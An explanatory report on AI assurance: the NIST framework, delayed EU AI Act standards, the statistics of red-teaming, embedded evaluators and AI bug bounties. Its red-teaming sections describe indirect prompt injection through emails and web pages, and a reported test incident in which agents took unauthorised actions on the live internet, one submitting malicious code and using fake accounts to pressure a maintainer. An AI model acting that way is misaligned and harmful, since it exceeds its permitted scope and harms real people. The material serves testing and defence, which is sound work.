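The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework divides risk management into four functions. "Govern" covers policies and responsibilities, "map" covers the system's purpose, setting and likely effects, "measure" covers testing and tracking the identified risks, and "manage" covers deciding which risks to treat first and how to respond. The functions break down into 72 more specific outcomes, and organisations choose the ones that suit their circumstances.

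Several of the outcomes under "measure" concern how the system behaves. One is for the organisation to show that the system is valid and reliable, and to document how far its results apply beyond the conditions in which it was developed. For a flood-mapping model trained on European rivers, this would mean recording that nobody had tested it on the Mekong. Another is for people who did not build the system to assess it regularly.

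NIST doesn't certify anyone against the framework, and there is no fixed set of evidence for an auditor to examine. A customer can ask an organisation which outcomes it has adopted and for the test results behind them. An organisation that says it follows the framework may run a serious testing programme or may only have filled in a spreadsheet once. The claim can be checked only when a contract or a regulator specifies the outcomes and the evidence.

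### When a standard acquires legal force

None of these four documents gives an organisation a legal presumption that it complies with the European Union's AI Act. Only a harmonised standard can do that. The Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Examples on the European Commission's *AI Act* page include software that sorts job applications and safety components in critical infrastructure. The duties are broad. Article 15, for example, requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity but sets no figure for any of them.

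The EU has used the same method to fill such gaps since 1985. The law sets essential requirements, and the Commission asks the European standards organisations to write the technical detail. For AI, these are CEN and CENELEC, private bodies made up of national standards organisations. Their joint committee on AI is called JTC 21. When they deliver a standard, the Commission checks whether it meets the law and the Commission's request, and if it does, cites it in the EU's Official Journal.

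From then on, providers who follow the standard are presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers, though an authority can rebut this with evidence that a system breaks the law. Other providers can still comply, but they have to make their own case that, for example, their level of robustness is appropriate. For most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself, so the presumption can apply to a system that no outsider has examined.

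Article 17 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. The European Commission rejected ISO/IEC 42001 as the standard for this requirement. In its reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, it explained that the standard and the Act differ fundamentally on what "risk" means and on what the management system is for. The Act is concerned with risks to people's health, safety and rights, while a general management standard also serves the organisation's own objectives. A supplier's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate therefore does not certify compliance with the AI Act.

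### The missed deadlines

According to the European Parliament's research briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the Commission requested the standards in May 2023, for delivery by April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline, then missed the Commission's extended deadline of August 2025.

The European Union then had to delay the law's high-risk duties because the standards were not ready. Its *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026, nine days before most of those duties were due to apply. It changed their dates as follows.

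| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI built into products that other EU safety laws already regulate | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

EN 18286, the first harmonised standard, sets out a quality management system for organisations in any sector that provide AI systems (CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026)). CEN and CENELEC approved it in the summer of 2026, and its presumption of conformity took effect on 14 October, after the Commission cited it in the Official Journal, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. A week later, the Parliament's briefing described all the other harmonised standards as still under development.

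Those others include most of what would bear on how a system behaves. Portail Qualité's list of drafts has titles on risk management, bias, datasets, cybersecurity and the evaluation of computer vision. The computer vision draft is the closest to satellite imagery. On an earlier Portail Qualité list, prEN 18229-2 was a draft on accuracy and robustness. By July 2026 that number belonged to a draft on transparency, and no title on the newer list mentioned robustness. The list covers only major projects, so the work may continue under another name, but in 2026 providers had no European standard to consult on what "appropriate" robustness meant.

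By October 2026, the Commission hadn't requested any standards for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. It directs their developers to a code of practice instead, but following the code doesn't give them a presumption of conformity.

### Three objections to standards-making

Critics say that standards come too slowly for AI, that the industry shapes them, and that they certify process instead of performance.

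The record supports the first complaint. The EU postponed, by 12 to 16 months, duties meant to protect people, and the opening recitals of the amending law refer to the delayed standards (Council of the EU, 2026). The usual reply is that AI is hard to standardise. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) points to stochastic behaviour and dependence on data. A model that can answer the same question differently each time may pass a test once and fail it the next time, so a standard has to specify how many times to repeat the test and how to treat the variation. A model retrained on new data is in effect a new product. These are good reasons for a standard to take years, but some providers need one by a fixed date.

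CEN and CENELEC also took emergency measures, announced in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). A small group of experts already on the committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts, and a draft that did well in the public enquiry could skip the formal vote that normally follows. The aim was to have the standards available by the last quarter of 2026, and most were still in draft that October. The measures also gave more of the writing to fewer people, which strengthens the second complaint.

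Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that monitors lobbying, took that complaint to the European Ombudsman in July 2025. It argued that a few large companies dominated the work, and asked the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the clients of any consultants among them. Outsiders can't easily check the charge. The *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) produces to open up the process, notes that confidentiality rules cover every ongoing project. A code of conduct also restricts participants from revealing who else took part. The Commission said that even it could see only which national body had appointed each expert.

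The Commission replied that industry belongs at the centre of the process because the work needs technical experts and companies are the main users of the resulting standards. It also cited a 2025 committee questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. But the Commission says it has no official statistics, and an "independent" may be a consultant with industry clients, which is the kind of tie the complainant wanted to know about. The figure also doesn't show who had time to write the drafts.

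There is better evidence against the claim that industry alone writes the standards. An association for small businesses chairs the working group responsible for the drafts on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. The consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group and contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*. The EU gives ANEC an average of €1.37 million a year for all its standards work, and gives the trade union confederation €366,000. The Commission acknowledges that such groups still struggle with the length of the process and the cost of taking part.

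The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026. The decision, summarised in the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), found no maladministration. It found that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable and that it reviews the substance of each standard before approving it. Two days after the inquiry closed, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) publicised the decision's suggestions for several ways the Commission could press the standards bodies for more openness. These are only suggestions, and in April Anjinho (2026) was still asking whether the Commission had any legal means to require more transparency.

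The dispute is partly about when a standard becomes law. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2024 that the public interest requires access to harmonised standards, because they form part of EU law. The Commission interprets the ruling as applying only once it has cited a standard in the Official Journal. Under that interpretation, drafts, minutes and experts' contributions remain closed, so the public cannot see who argued for a weaker standard, although anyone may comment on a draft during the public enquiry.

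The third complaint, about process and performance, matters most to someone who relies on a flood map. ISO/IEC 42001 and EN 18286 both concern the organisation, and EN 18286 is so far the only standard that gives a presumption of conformity under the AI Act. Under the Commission's checklist for harmonised standards, requirements should concern the product's design and properties, not the competence or resources of the company behind it, and tests should be reproducible. EN 18286 is hard to reconcile with the first criterion, mainly because Article 17 of the Act itself requires a management system.

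Defenders of process standards give two good reasons for leaving performance figures out of a general standard. A sound testing procedure remains useful after the model changes, whereas a certificate for one version may not. Also, no single score suits every use. A detection rate of 80 per cent might be adequate for a first look at a flood but unacceptable for finding tumours. These reasons don't justify certifying an organisation that has never set any figures for its own product, or has set them so loosely that it can't fail. Running the same tests on AI systems from certified and uncertified organisations would show whether certification makes any difference to performance.

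### Making "robust" testable

"The system shall be robust" is a requirement that no system can fail, because any test result is compatible with it. To make it testable, an engineer has to decide what the system should be robust against. Wind is a sensible choice for a radar flood map, because it roughens the water, which then returns more of the radar pulse and can pass for land. With invented figures, the requirement might become:

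| Part | Requirement for version 3 of the flood layer |
|---|---|
| Conditions | Open farmland in Europe, with wind of 8 to 12 metres per second during the satellite pass |
| Metric | Detection rate, the share of flooded reference points that the map marks as flooded |
| Threshold | A true detection rate above 80 per cent, shown with 95 per cent confidence |
| Data | Aerial photographs taken within three hours of the pass, of floods the developer did not use in training, labelled by people who have not seen the map |
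| Sample size | 400 independent flooded points, chosen at random |
| Pass mark | At least 334 of the 400 detected |

The pass mark is 334 points rather than 320 (80 per cent of 400) to allow for chance. If the true detection rate were 80 per cent, the number of points detected would vary around 320 with a standard deviation of √(400 × 0.8 × 0.2), or 8. A map that fell just short of the requirement would therefore reach 320 about half the time, but 334 only about 4 times in 100. With the stricter mark, some good maps would also fail, including about 18 in 100 of those with a true rate of 85 per cent. A larger sample would reduce that risk.

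The requirement has two loopholes. A map that marked every field as flooded would score 100 per cent, so the requirement needs a second test on dry land. To show, again with 95 per cent confidence, that the map wrongly marks fewer than 5 per cent of dry points, the developer can allow at most 12 errors in 400 points. The developer could also raise the score by extending the map's exclusion mask over all the difficult fields, unless every masked point counts as a miss.

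Points in the same flood tend to be right or wrong together, so they are not independent. Statisticians allow for this with a design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of points taken from each flood and *ρ* is the correlation between them. With 20 points per flood and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9. The developer then needs 400 × 2.9 = 1,160 points, from 58 floods, to learn as much as it would from 400 independent points.

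Few developers are likely to have aerial photographs of 58 windy floods on European farmland, all taken within three hours of a satellite pass. A developer with photographs of 15 such floods could collect 300 points, equivalent to about 103 independent points. With that sample, a map with a true detection rate of 85 per cent would fail the test about two times in three. The developer could look for more floods, accept a lower level of confidence, or make a weaker claim about the map.

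## How is an AI system red-teamed, and what does the result prove?

The robustness test for the flood map uses randomly chosen points so that it can estimate how often the map fails. A red team instead looks for the inputs most likely to cause a failure, so the number of failures it finds depends on the testers' skill and time as well as on the system.

Most published red-teaming covers generative AI, which produces text or images, and agents, which also take actions such as sending email. The same steps would apply to a model that reads satellite images. Suppose a regional emergency office uses an agent that reads incoming messages and the latest flood map, then drafts notices about road closures.

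### Planning the exercise

Planning starts with a threat model, a description of who might cause harm, how, and what would follow. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) divides a threat into five parts: the system, the actor the testers imitate, the actor's methods, the weakness those methods exploit, and the impact. The paper comes from Microsoft, whose AI red team had tested more than 100 products by October 2024. The actor may be an attacker or an ordinary user who runs into a failure by accident. At the emergency office, a hoaxer might hide text in an email so that the agent announces the closure of an open road. A duty officer in a hurry might get the same result by mistyping the name of a district.

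Microsoft's testers first choose an impact and then work backwards to the ways of causing it, so their findings are more likely to reflect real risks. They also consider what the system can do and where people will use it. A small model that can't decode scrambled text isn't vulnerable to instructions hidden in such text, so testing for them would probably waste time. A model that summarises patients' records needs more scrutiny than the same model helping someone write a story.

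The scope defines which version of the system the team will attack, what is off limits and when the exercise ends. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) lists questions for planners, including which safeguards the system already has, how much risk is acceptable, and whether someone else could reproduce the exercise. Planners must also choose between testing the model alone and testing the complete product. A filter in the product may stop an attack that works on the model alone, while testers who look only at the model will miss a badly protected database elsewhere in the product. One Microsoft operation extracted private user data by combining several hand-written prompts aimed at different parts of a product.

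Testers may have access only to the public chat window, or they may also have the model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training. With the parameters, they can calculate which small changes to an input push the model towards a failure. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that simpler methods often work as well, and most commercial systems don't give attackers the parameters. Extra access is still useful for assurance. If specialists find nothing even when they can switch off the filters and read the model's written reasoning, that is better evidence than finding nothing in an hour at the chat window.

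### Experts, crowds and programs

Feffer and colleagues studied six exercises that AI companies and a hacker conference had made public, and found three kinds of team. Some organisers picked experts in fields such as medicine, law or national security. Others recruited a crowd through online work platforms or at a live event. For the third kind, developers prompted or trained language models to red-team themselves.

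Experts usually had the most time. Two of the six exercises ran for six or seven months before the model's release, whereas crowd members spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task. With so little time, they tended to keep producing whatever failures came easily, and more complicated risks may have gone untested. Experts explored fewer subjects in more depth, but whoever chose the experts influenced which subjects they covered. At the emergency office, a security specialist would probably think of forged emails, and a local volunteer might know that two roads in the district share a name.

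A human tester tries something, reads the reply and adapts. An automated search generates thousands of attempts, keeps those that came closest to a failure, varies them and tries again. In *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies*, Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026) describe manual work as slow, costly and sometimes inconsistent, and automation as a way to test more widely and repeat tests more often. But an automated search finds only failures that its scoring rule can detect. In the exercises that Feffer and colleagues reviewed, the automated teams relied on classifiers trained on existing collections of offensive replies, which covered only some kinds of offence. At Microsoft, people decide what to look for and a program called PyRIT multiplies their attempts.

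### Scoring, repair and retest

After the attempts, somebody has to decide which ones succeeded. This is easy if the question is whether the agent sent a confidential file, but harder if it is whether a paragraph of advice is harmful. The usual summary is the attack success rate, the number of successful attempts divided by all attempts. Srivastava and colleagues caution that the rate can change from one session to the next, so testers should repeat the exercise before quoting a figure. They also want the attempts to suit the application, because a banking chatbot's score on questions unrelated to banking is little evidence of its safety in a bank.

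Large exercises usually need an AI judge, and even a good one can distort a low success rate. Suppose a team makes 10,000 attempts, of which 100 really succeed. A judge that correctly flags 90 per cent of the successes and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the failures will report 90 real successes and 99 false ones. The published rate would be 1.9 per cent instead of 1 per cent, and more than half of the reported successes would be mistakes. Human reviewers can correct this by rechecking everything the judge flagged and a sample of what it did not flag.

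The red-team report should let another team reproduce each failure. Feffer and colleagues also recommend that it record the time, money and computing power used, explain why anything was withheld, and name who is responsible for fixes. No international standard yet prescribes the report's contents, since ISO's document on red-teaming is at an early stage.

At Microsoft, the red team only identifies risks, and the product teams develop the fixes. The retest after a fix has to cover more than the original attack, because the fix may block one wording but not a close variant. It should also include ordinary requests, because an emergency agent that rejected every email mentioning a flood would pass the security retest but be useless. Feffer and colleagues cite research on models so cautious that they refused to explain how to buy a can of Coke.

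Repairs can be quick. In 2025 CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards and testing, found two vulnerabilities in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent. An attack using them got past the product's protections about half the time, and OpenAI fixed both vulnerabilities within one business day, according to *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025). Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was also testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse every week. Weekly rounds let testers check a repair while they still remember how they broke the earlier version.

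### Keeping the test contained

Red-teaming an agent can cause harm, because the agent can act. On 28 July 2026, AISI's security staff noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that conceals where internet traffic comes from. They reviewed 122 runs in which several models attempted the same hacking challenge. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that in 10 of these runs an agent had taken unauthorised action on the live internet against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

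In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The project did not accept the code, and AISI has found no evidence of harm. AISI had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking. It acknowledges that its design choices helped make the behaviour possible.

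*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the incident in simulation. In its written reasoning, the model often concluded, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where it answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers gave similar results, though the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5. The researchers recommend that evaluators take bad behaviour in a simulation seriously even if the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated.

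The practical lesson in UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) is that a test environment must prevent harm no matter how the model behaves. For the emergency office, this means giving the agent a copy of the mailbox, fictional contacts and no connection to the system that publishes closures. Somebody should also try to breach the test environment before the agent runs in it, and monitor its network traffic during the test.

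### From DEF CON to the Gray Swan competitions

In 2023 DEF CON, a leading hacker conference, hosted a public exercise that *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) calls the largest AI red-teaming event up to that time. Feffer and colleagues studied it as one of six cases. Participants attacked various models through an interface in a single round, and each person had time for only one task. The exercise introduced many people to AI red-teaming, but the format was bound to favour easy failures because nobody could spend longer on a difficult idea.

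Gray Swan, a security company in Pittsburgh, ran a red-teaming competition from 8 March to 6 April 2025, sponsored by AISI and leading AI companies. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that nearly 2,000 people competed for a share of $171,800 by attacking agents based on 22 models in 44 simulated workplaces. The organisers hid the models' names and gave each agent rules to follow and simulated tools. An attempt succeeded if the agent broke a specified rule, for example by disclosing a patient's records. An AI judge made the first decision, and human experts from AISI were available for appeals.

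The participants made about 1.8 million attempts, and more than 62,000 succeeded. All 22 models failed repeatedly on every kind of behaviour the organisers had targeted. The most effective method was indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material the agent will read, such as a web page or an email. It succeeded 27.1 per cent of the time on average, compared with 5.7 per cent for attacks typed directly into the chat. The emergency office would therefore face more danger from its incoming email than from messages typed into the chat.

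These data do not give a single success rate. Dividing 62,000 by 1.8 million gives 3.4 per cent, but the published average is 12.7 per cent, mainly, it seems, because the published figure counts user sessions, and one session can contain many attempts. OpenAI's o3 was added late in the competition, after participants had practised, and the organisers warn that this may have inflated its rate. Anyone comparing two systems by attack success rate should check that the testers had the same experience, time and definition of an attempt.

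The organisers then selected 4,700 of the successful attacks and tried them on 19 models. One attempt produced violations for 20 to 60 per cent of the behaviours, depending on the model, and after ten attempts the rate approached 100 per cent for most models. These rates are high partly because every selected attack had already worked on at least one model, so they don't describe a typical attacker's first try. The results also show that attacks transfer between models, since two of the models that failed had not been in the competition. Models from the same developer tended to share weaknesses, and more capable models were not reliably more resistant. An office that builds an agent on a commercial model therefore probably inherits weaknesses that people have already found elsewhere.

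Gray Swan relaunched its competition platform on 20 October 2026 with $300,000 in prizes for indirect prompt injection, sponsored by Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) describes precautions against the kind of incident AISI had in July. Gray Swan builds simulated environments, tests whether an agent can escape from them, and monitors what agents do. A human participant must direct each agent, and the company bans anyone who ignores a misbehaving agent. It also runs private competitions for AI companies, in which vetted testers sign confidentiality agreements and sometimes test models without safeguards.

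Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that models have become much harder to break since the first competition in September 2024. At that time, skilled participants could usually defeat even the best-protected models within about a day. The company's newer tests support this, though they measure something different from the 2025 competition. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* estimates the chance that one attempt gets a model to help with chemical weapons despite its safeguards. In November 2026 the estimates were 1.4 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

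The work also demands more of the testers. The best performer on the original platform was a Melbourne lawyer with a talent for tricking chatbots. Attacking an agent may involve preparing websites and forum posts for it to read, and Fredrikson says fewer people are now both able and willing to do it. A drop in successful attacks could therefore mean that models have improved or that the best attackers have left. Similarly, a software bug bounty may receive few reports because testers have left, even if bugs remain.

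### What a clean result proves

If a system's true failure rate is *p*, the chance that none of a red team's *n* independent attempts succeeds is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95 per cent upper bound on *p* is the value at which this chance drops to 5 per cent, since any higher rate would make it even smaller. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the bound is about 3/*n*.

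| Independent attempts, all clean | 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate | Failures in a million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 per cent | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1 per cent | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01 per cent | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001 per cent | 1 |

A system that shows no failures in 300 attempts could still fail 10,000 times in a million uses. To show that it fails no more than once in a million uses, a team would need three million attempts without a failure, more than all the participants made in the 2025 competition.

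The formula assumes that the attempts are independent, which they rarely are in red-teaming. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports research suggesting that a large collection of attacks may contain the same one many times over. Training on more attacks even left agents easier to hijack. Repetition also weakens clean results. Few red teams could say how correlated their attempts are, but suppose that 300 attempts consist of 10 ideas in 30 variants each, with an invented correlation of 0.5 between variants. The design effect is then 1 + 29 × 0.5 = 15.5, so the team has learned roughly as much as it would from 19 independent attempts, and the upper bound rises from 1 per cent to about 14 per cent.

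Even perfectly independent attempts wouldn't give a bound that applies to attackers. The formula estimates how often the system fails on inputs drawn from the same mixture as the tests, but attackers choose their inputs. Suppose an agent fails on only one in ten million possible messages. Three thousand random messages would almost certainly miss the failure, and the calculated bound of 0.1 per cent would be correct for random messages. But an attacker who finds a message that causes the failure can send it repeatedly and publish it for others to use, so the system may fail on close to 100 per cent of the messages they send.

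Attackers also learn something from each refusal about what the system rejects, so their hundredth attempt may have a much better chance than their first. Persistence helps them even if they learn nothing. If every attempt had an independent 1.4 per cent chance of success, Gray Swan's figure for GPT-6.2 Astra, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success after 50 attempts. At 5.7 per cent, 12 attempts would be enough. In practice some requests may fail every time and others succeed quickly, so these numbers only illustrate how fast a low rate adds up.

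A red-team exercise that finds no failures can support a claim about effort, for example that four specialists with full access spent three weeks trying to make the agent announce a false closure and did not succeed. A reader can compare those resources with a likely attacker's. The time taken to break a system is useful for the same reason. In Gray Swan's first competition, some open models were broken within minutes, while the best-protected ones withstood attacks for many hours. A claim based on a failed attempt applies only to the version tested and the methods known at the time, so some developers keep a paid programme open between exercises.

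### The charge of "security theater"

Feffer and colleagues wrote that presenting red-teaming as a cure for every AI risk "verge[s] on security theater", meaning a measure that makes people feel safer without making them much safer. A US presidential order had recently mentioned red-teaming eight times, but its definition did not specify who should do the testing, what they should look for or what should happen afterwards. A company could meet that definition with months of expert work or an afternoon of casual prompting.

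All six exercises in the study found harmful or risky behaviour, but none led to a decision not to release the model. Organisers published examples of the failures in only half the cases, and nobody disclosed the full cost. Outsiders often couldn't tell whether the fixes had worked. The researchers suspect that in-house teams may never recommend blocking a release because of conflicts of interest, while outside teams that might recommend it usually can't enforce it.

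They also questioned what red teams look for. Of the 104 research papers they surveyed, 69 dealt only with outputs that not everyone considers harmful, such as violent images, and 19 dealt only with failures that are unacceptable in any context, such as leaking private data. This matters for assurance because testers can score the second kind of failure far more consistently.

One answer to the charge is that red-teaming can be useful without blocking a release. Developers who can repair a failure don't need to cancel the product, as when OpenAI repaired ChatGPT Agent in one day. OpenAI also says that outside assessments have influenced its deployment decisions. This answer is reasonable, but a developer that relies on it should publish the retest. Otherwise outsiders have to take its word that the repair works, which was part of the original complaint.

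Bullwinkel and colleagues, writing partly in response to such scepticism, argue that red teams find harms that other tests miss. A benchmark can measure only harms that someone has already defined. Microsoft's testers connected a language model to speech software to see whether it could run a telephone scam by itself, a danger for which they had no ready-made test. Feffer and colleagues agree, having found that red-teaming in every case revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed, but they dispute the claims people make for it. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* similarly calls it a small part of the tools needed, and criticises current practice for concentrating on technical faults in models.

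Agreed rules for red-teaming would make it harder to pass off a casual exercise as a serious one. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked more than 20 specialists from industry, government and research which security projects would achieve most for their cost. Specifications for rigorous red-teaming came second in the top ten. Three of the authors work for Irregular, which sells red-teaming and could profit from such specifications. They disclose this, and independent reviewers checked the paper with the conflict in mind.

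It is fair to call red-teaming theatre when a company announces only that it has red-teamed a product. That criticism is much weaker when the company also publishes the threat model, what access and how much time the testers had, the failures they found and the results of the retest.

### Assessors inside the company

Even a well-documented exercise can come too late, because outside testers have usually received a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the most serious failures happen earlier, while the developer is training the model or using it internally. Its example is an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. According to Apollo, tests of the final version could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier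 in development.

In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI published principles for outside assessors the same month, and that one principle gives the company time to fix problems before publication. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Mowshowitz (2026) collects many of the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

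| Assessor | What it examines | Arrangements |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | Sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks from early December, with a public report |
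| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers and publishes some findings |

Only part of this is red-teaming. METR will run experiments to provoke misbehaviour, while Transluce will mostly review tests that OpenAI designed, which is closer to an audit. Both can see records that no public competition offers, such as transcripts of earlier training runs.

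Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms in unusual detail. Transluce accepts no payment, although OpenAI covers the computing costs, and it has editorial control of its report. OpenAI approves the staff, decides whether to grant further access and can ask Transluce to redact non-public information. Transluce may publish which requests OpenAI refused and how the restrictions affected its conclusions. Apollo has a similar right to explain the limits of its work, and OpenAI can't demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable.

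In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), critics said these arrangements fall well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. She said colleagues help assessors find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's and plans a broader assessment in early 2027.

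The restriction on publication may matter more than the missing messages. Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish results about such models. Its full findings will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If the most serious failures occur before release, as Apollo argues, the public won't be able to read what Transluce found about them.

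## How do bug bounties work for AI systems?

A bug bounty is open to anyone who accepts its published rules, whereas the assessors inside OpenAI work on negotiated terms. Some parts of a bounty programme are poorly suited to problems with an AI model's behaviour rather than mistakes in the code.

### From report to payment

A bug bounty programme's scope determines which findings it pays for. OpenAI has two programmes. Its Security Bug Bounty, which began in April 2023 according to ITPro's *OpenAI announces five-fold increase in bug bounty reward*, covers conventional vulnerabilities, such as a way to reach data without permission. Its Safety Bug Bounty, which OpenAI (2026) announced in March, covers abuse and safety risks that may not count as security vulnerabilities. A tester who discovers that text hidden on a web page can make an AI agent email its user's private files to a stranger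 would report it to the safety programme. If she chooses the wrong programme, OpenAI's staff can move her report to the other.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) lists the usual rules for testing. Researchers must stay within scope, avoid disrupting the service and leave other people's data alone. If they come across private data by accident, they must stop, report it at once and delete their copies. In return, a safe harbour protects them from legal action.

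The next step is triage. GitHub, which hosts software projects and runs its own bounty, asks that reports include a short summary, steps to reproduce the problem with evidence such as screenshots, and a statement of what an attacker could achieve. A reviewer checks that the problem is in scope and new, then repeats the steps.

The reviewer's severity rating largely determines the payment. GitHub (2026) replaced its payment ranges with a fixed sum for each of four severity levels, because the ranges left testers uncertain and made work for its staff. OpenAI still uses ranges and pays more for reports with good evidence. The tester normally keeps the details private for an agreed period, usually 90 days, and may then publish them.

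### When the defect is in the model's behaviour

A reviewer can usually check a report of a software bug by repeating the steps and watching the software fail. A report that a model made a mistake is harder to judge, because everyone expects models to make some. Cattell and colleagues use the example of a spam filter. The developer learns almost nothing from one missed email, and even thousands may lead only to a routine update of the training data. A repeatable method for getting any email past the filter is much more useful.

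Their paper also describes a hypothetical malware detector that is documented to miss 10 per cent of malicious files. Suppose a tester submits 100 files that it missed. If the detector has scanned a million malicious files, it should have missed about 100,000, so her 100 are consistent with the documentation. If she had instead picked 1,000 malicious files at random and the detector had missed 150, that would be evidence that it performs worse than documented. At the documented rate it would miss about 100, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.1 × 0.9), or 9.5, and 150 is more than five standard deviations above that. Few bounty hunters test this way, because they are paid only for the failures they find.

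Outputs also vary between runs. For hijacked agents, OpenAI requires the behaviour to be reproducible at least 50 per cent of the time. An attack that works half the time will succeed 12 or more times in 20 tries about one time in four, so 12 successes out of 20 is weak evidence that an attack meets the requirement. A tester would need 15 successes out of 20 to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the true rate is above half.

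OpenAI's threshold protects reviewers from flukes, but it also excludes attacks that matter. If an attacker planted the same text in front of 1,000 agents and it worked 10 per cent of the time, it would hijack about 100 of them. That success rate is well below the 50 per cent OpenAI requires.

Companies disagree about how serious a given behaviour is and whether it is their responsibility. OpenAI pays for reports of third-party prompt injection that reliably makes an agent do harm or leak data. Microsoft's bounty, as Cattell and colleagues describe it, excluded prompt injection unless it reached other users' privileged information. GitHub generally treats prompt injection as the user's responsibility when the user chose to give the AI tool the untrusted content. That reasoning is sound when a programmer downloads a suspicious project and asks an assistant to analyse it, but it would be less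 convincing for an agent that reads web pages its user never sees. Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* acknowledged that the industry had not yet had a chance to form norms about bugs in generative AI.

One flaw can affect several companies' models. In the 2025 Gray Swan competition, attacks that broke one model often broke others. A tester who finds such an attack has to report it to each developer separately, under different rules, and may get paid by one and turned away by the next. If the first company to fix the problem lets the tester publish, users of the other models are exposed. Software has coordination centres and the CVE list of known vulnerabilities for cases like this. Cattell and colleagues found that CVE identifiers were rare for online services, which is how most people use AI models, and that the field had no agreed classification of harms.

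Repair is uncertain too. Fixing a flaw may mean retraining the model, changing its design or even redefining its purpose. A flaw that disappears in one version can return in the next. Users of an online model often can't tell which version they are using, so a tester whose attack stops working may not know whether the company fixed the cause, blocked her wording or replaced the model for some other reason.

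### What companies pay for

Security bounties pay the most. OpenAI raised its maximum reward from $20,000 to $100,000 in March 2025. Since November 2026, a critical vulnerability in a core product such as ChatGPT has earned a base reward of up to $30,000, according to *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026). An exceptional vulnerability can still earn $100,000, or up to $172,000 with bonuses for good evidence and for testers with a track record. Measured at the middle of each reward range, OpenAI now offers on average over four times as much as before for findings rated medium, high or critical.

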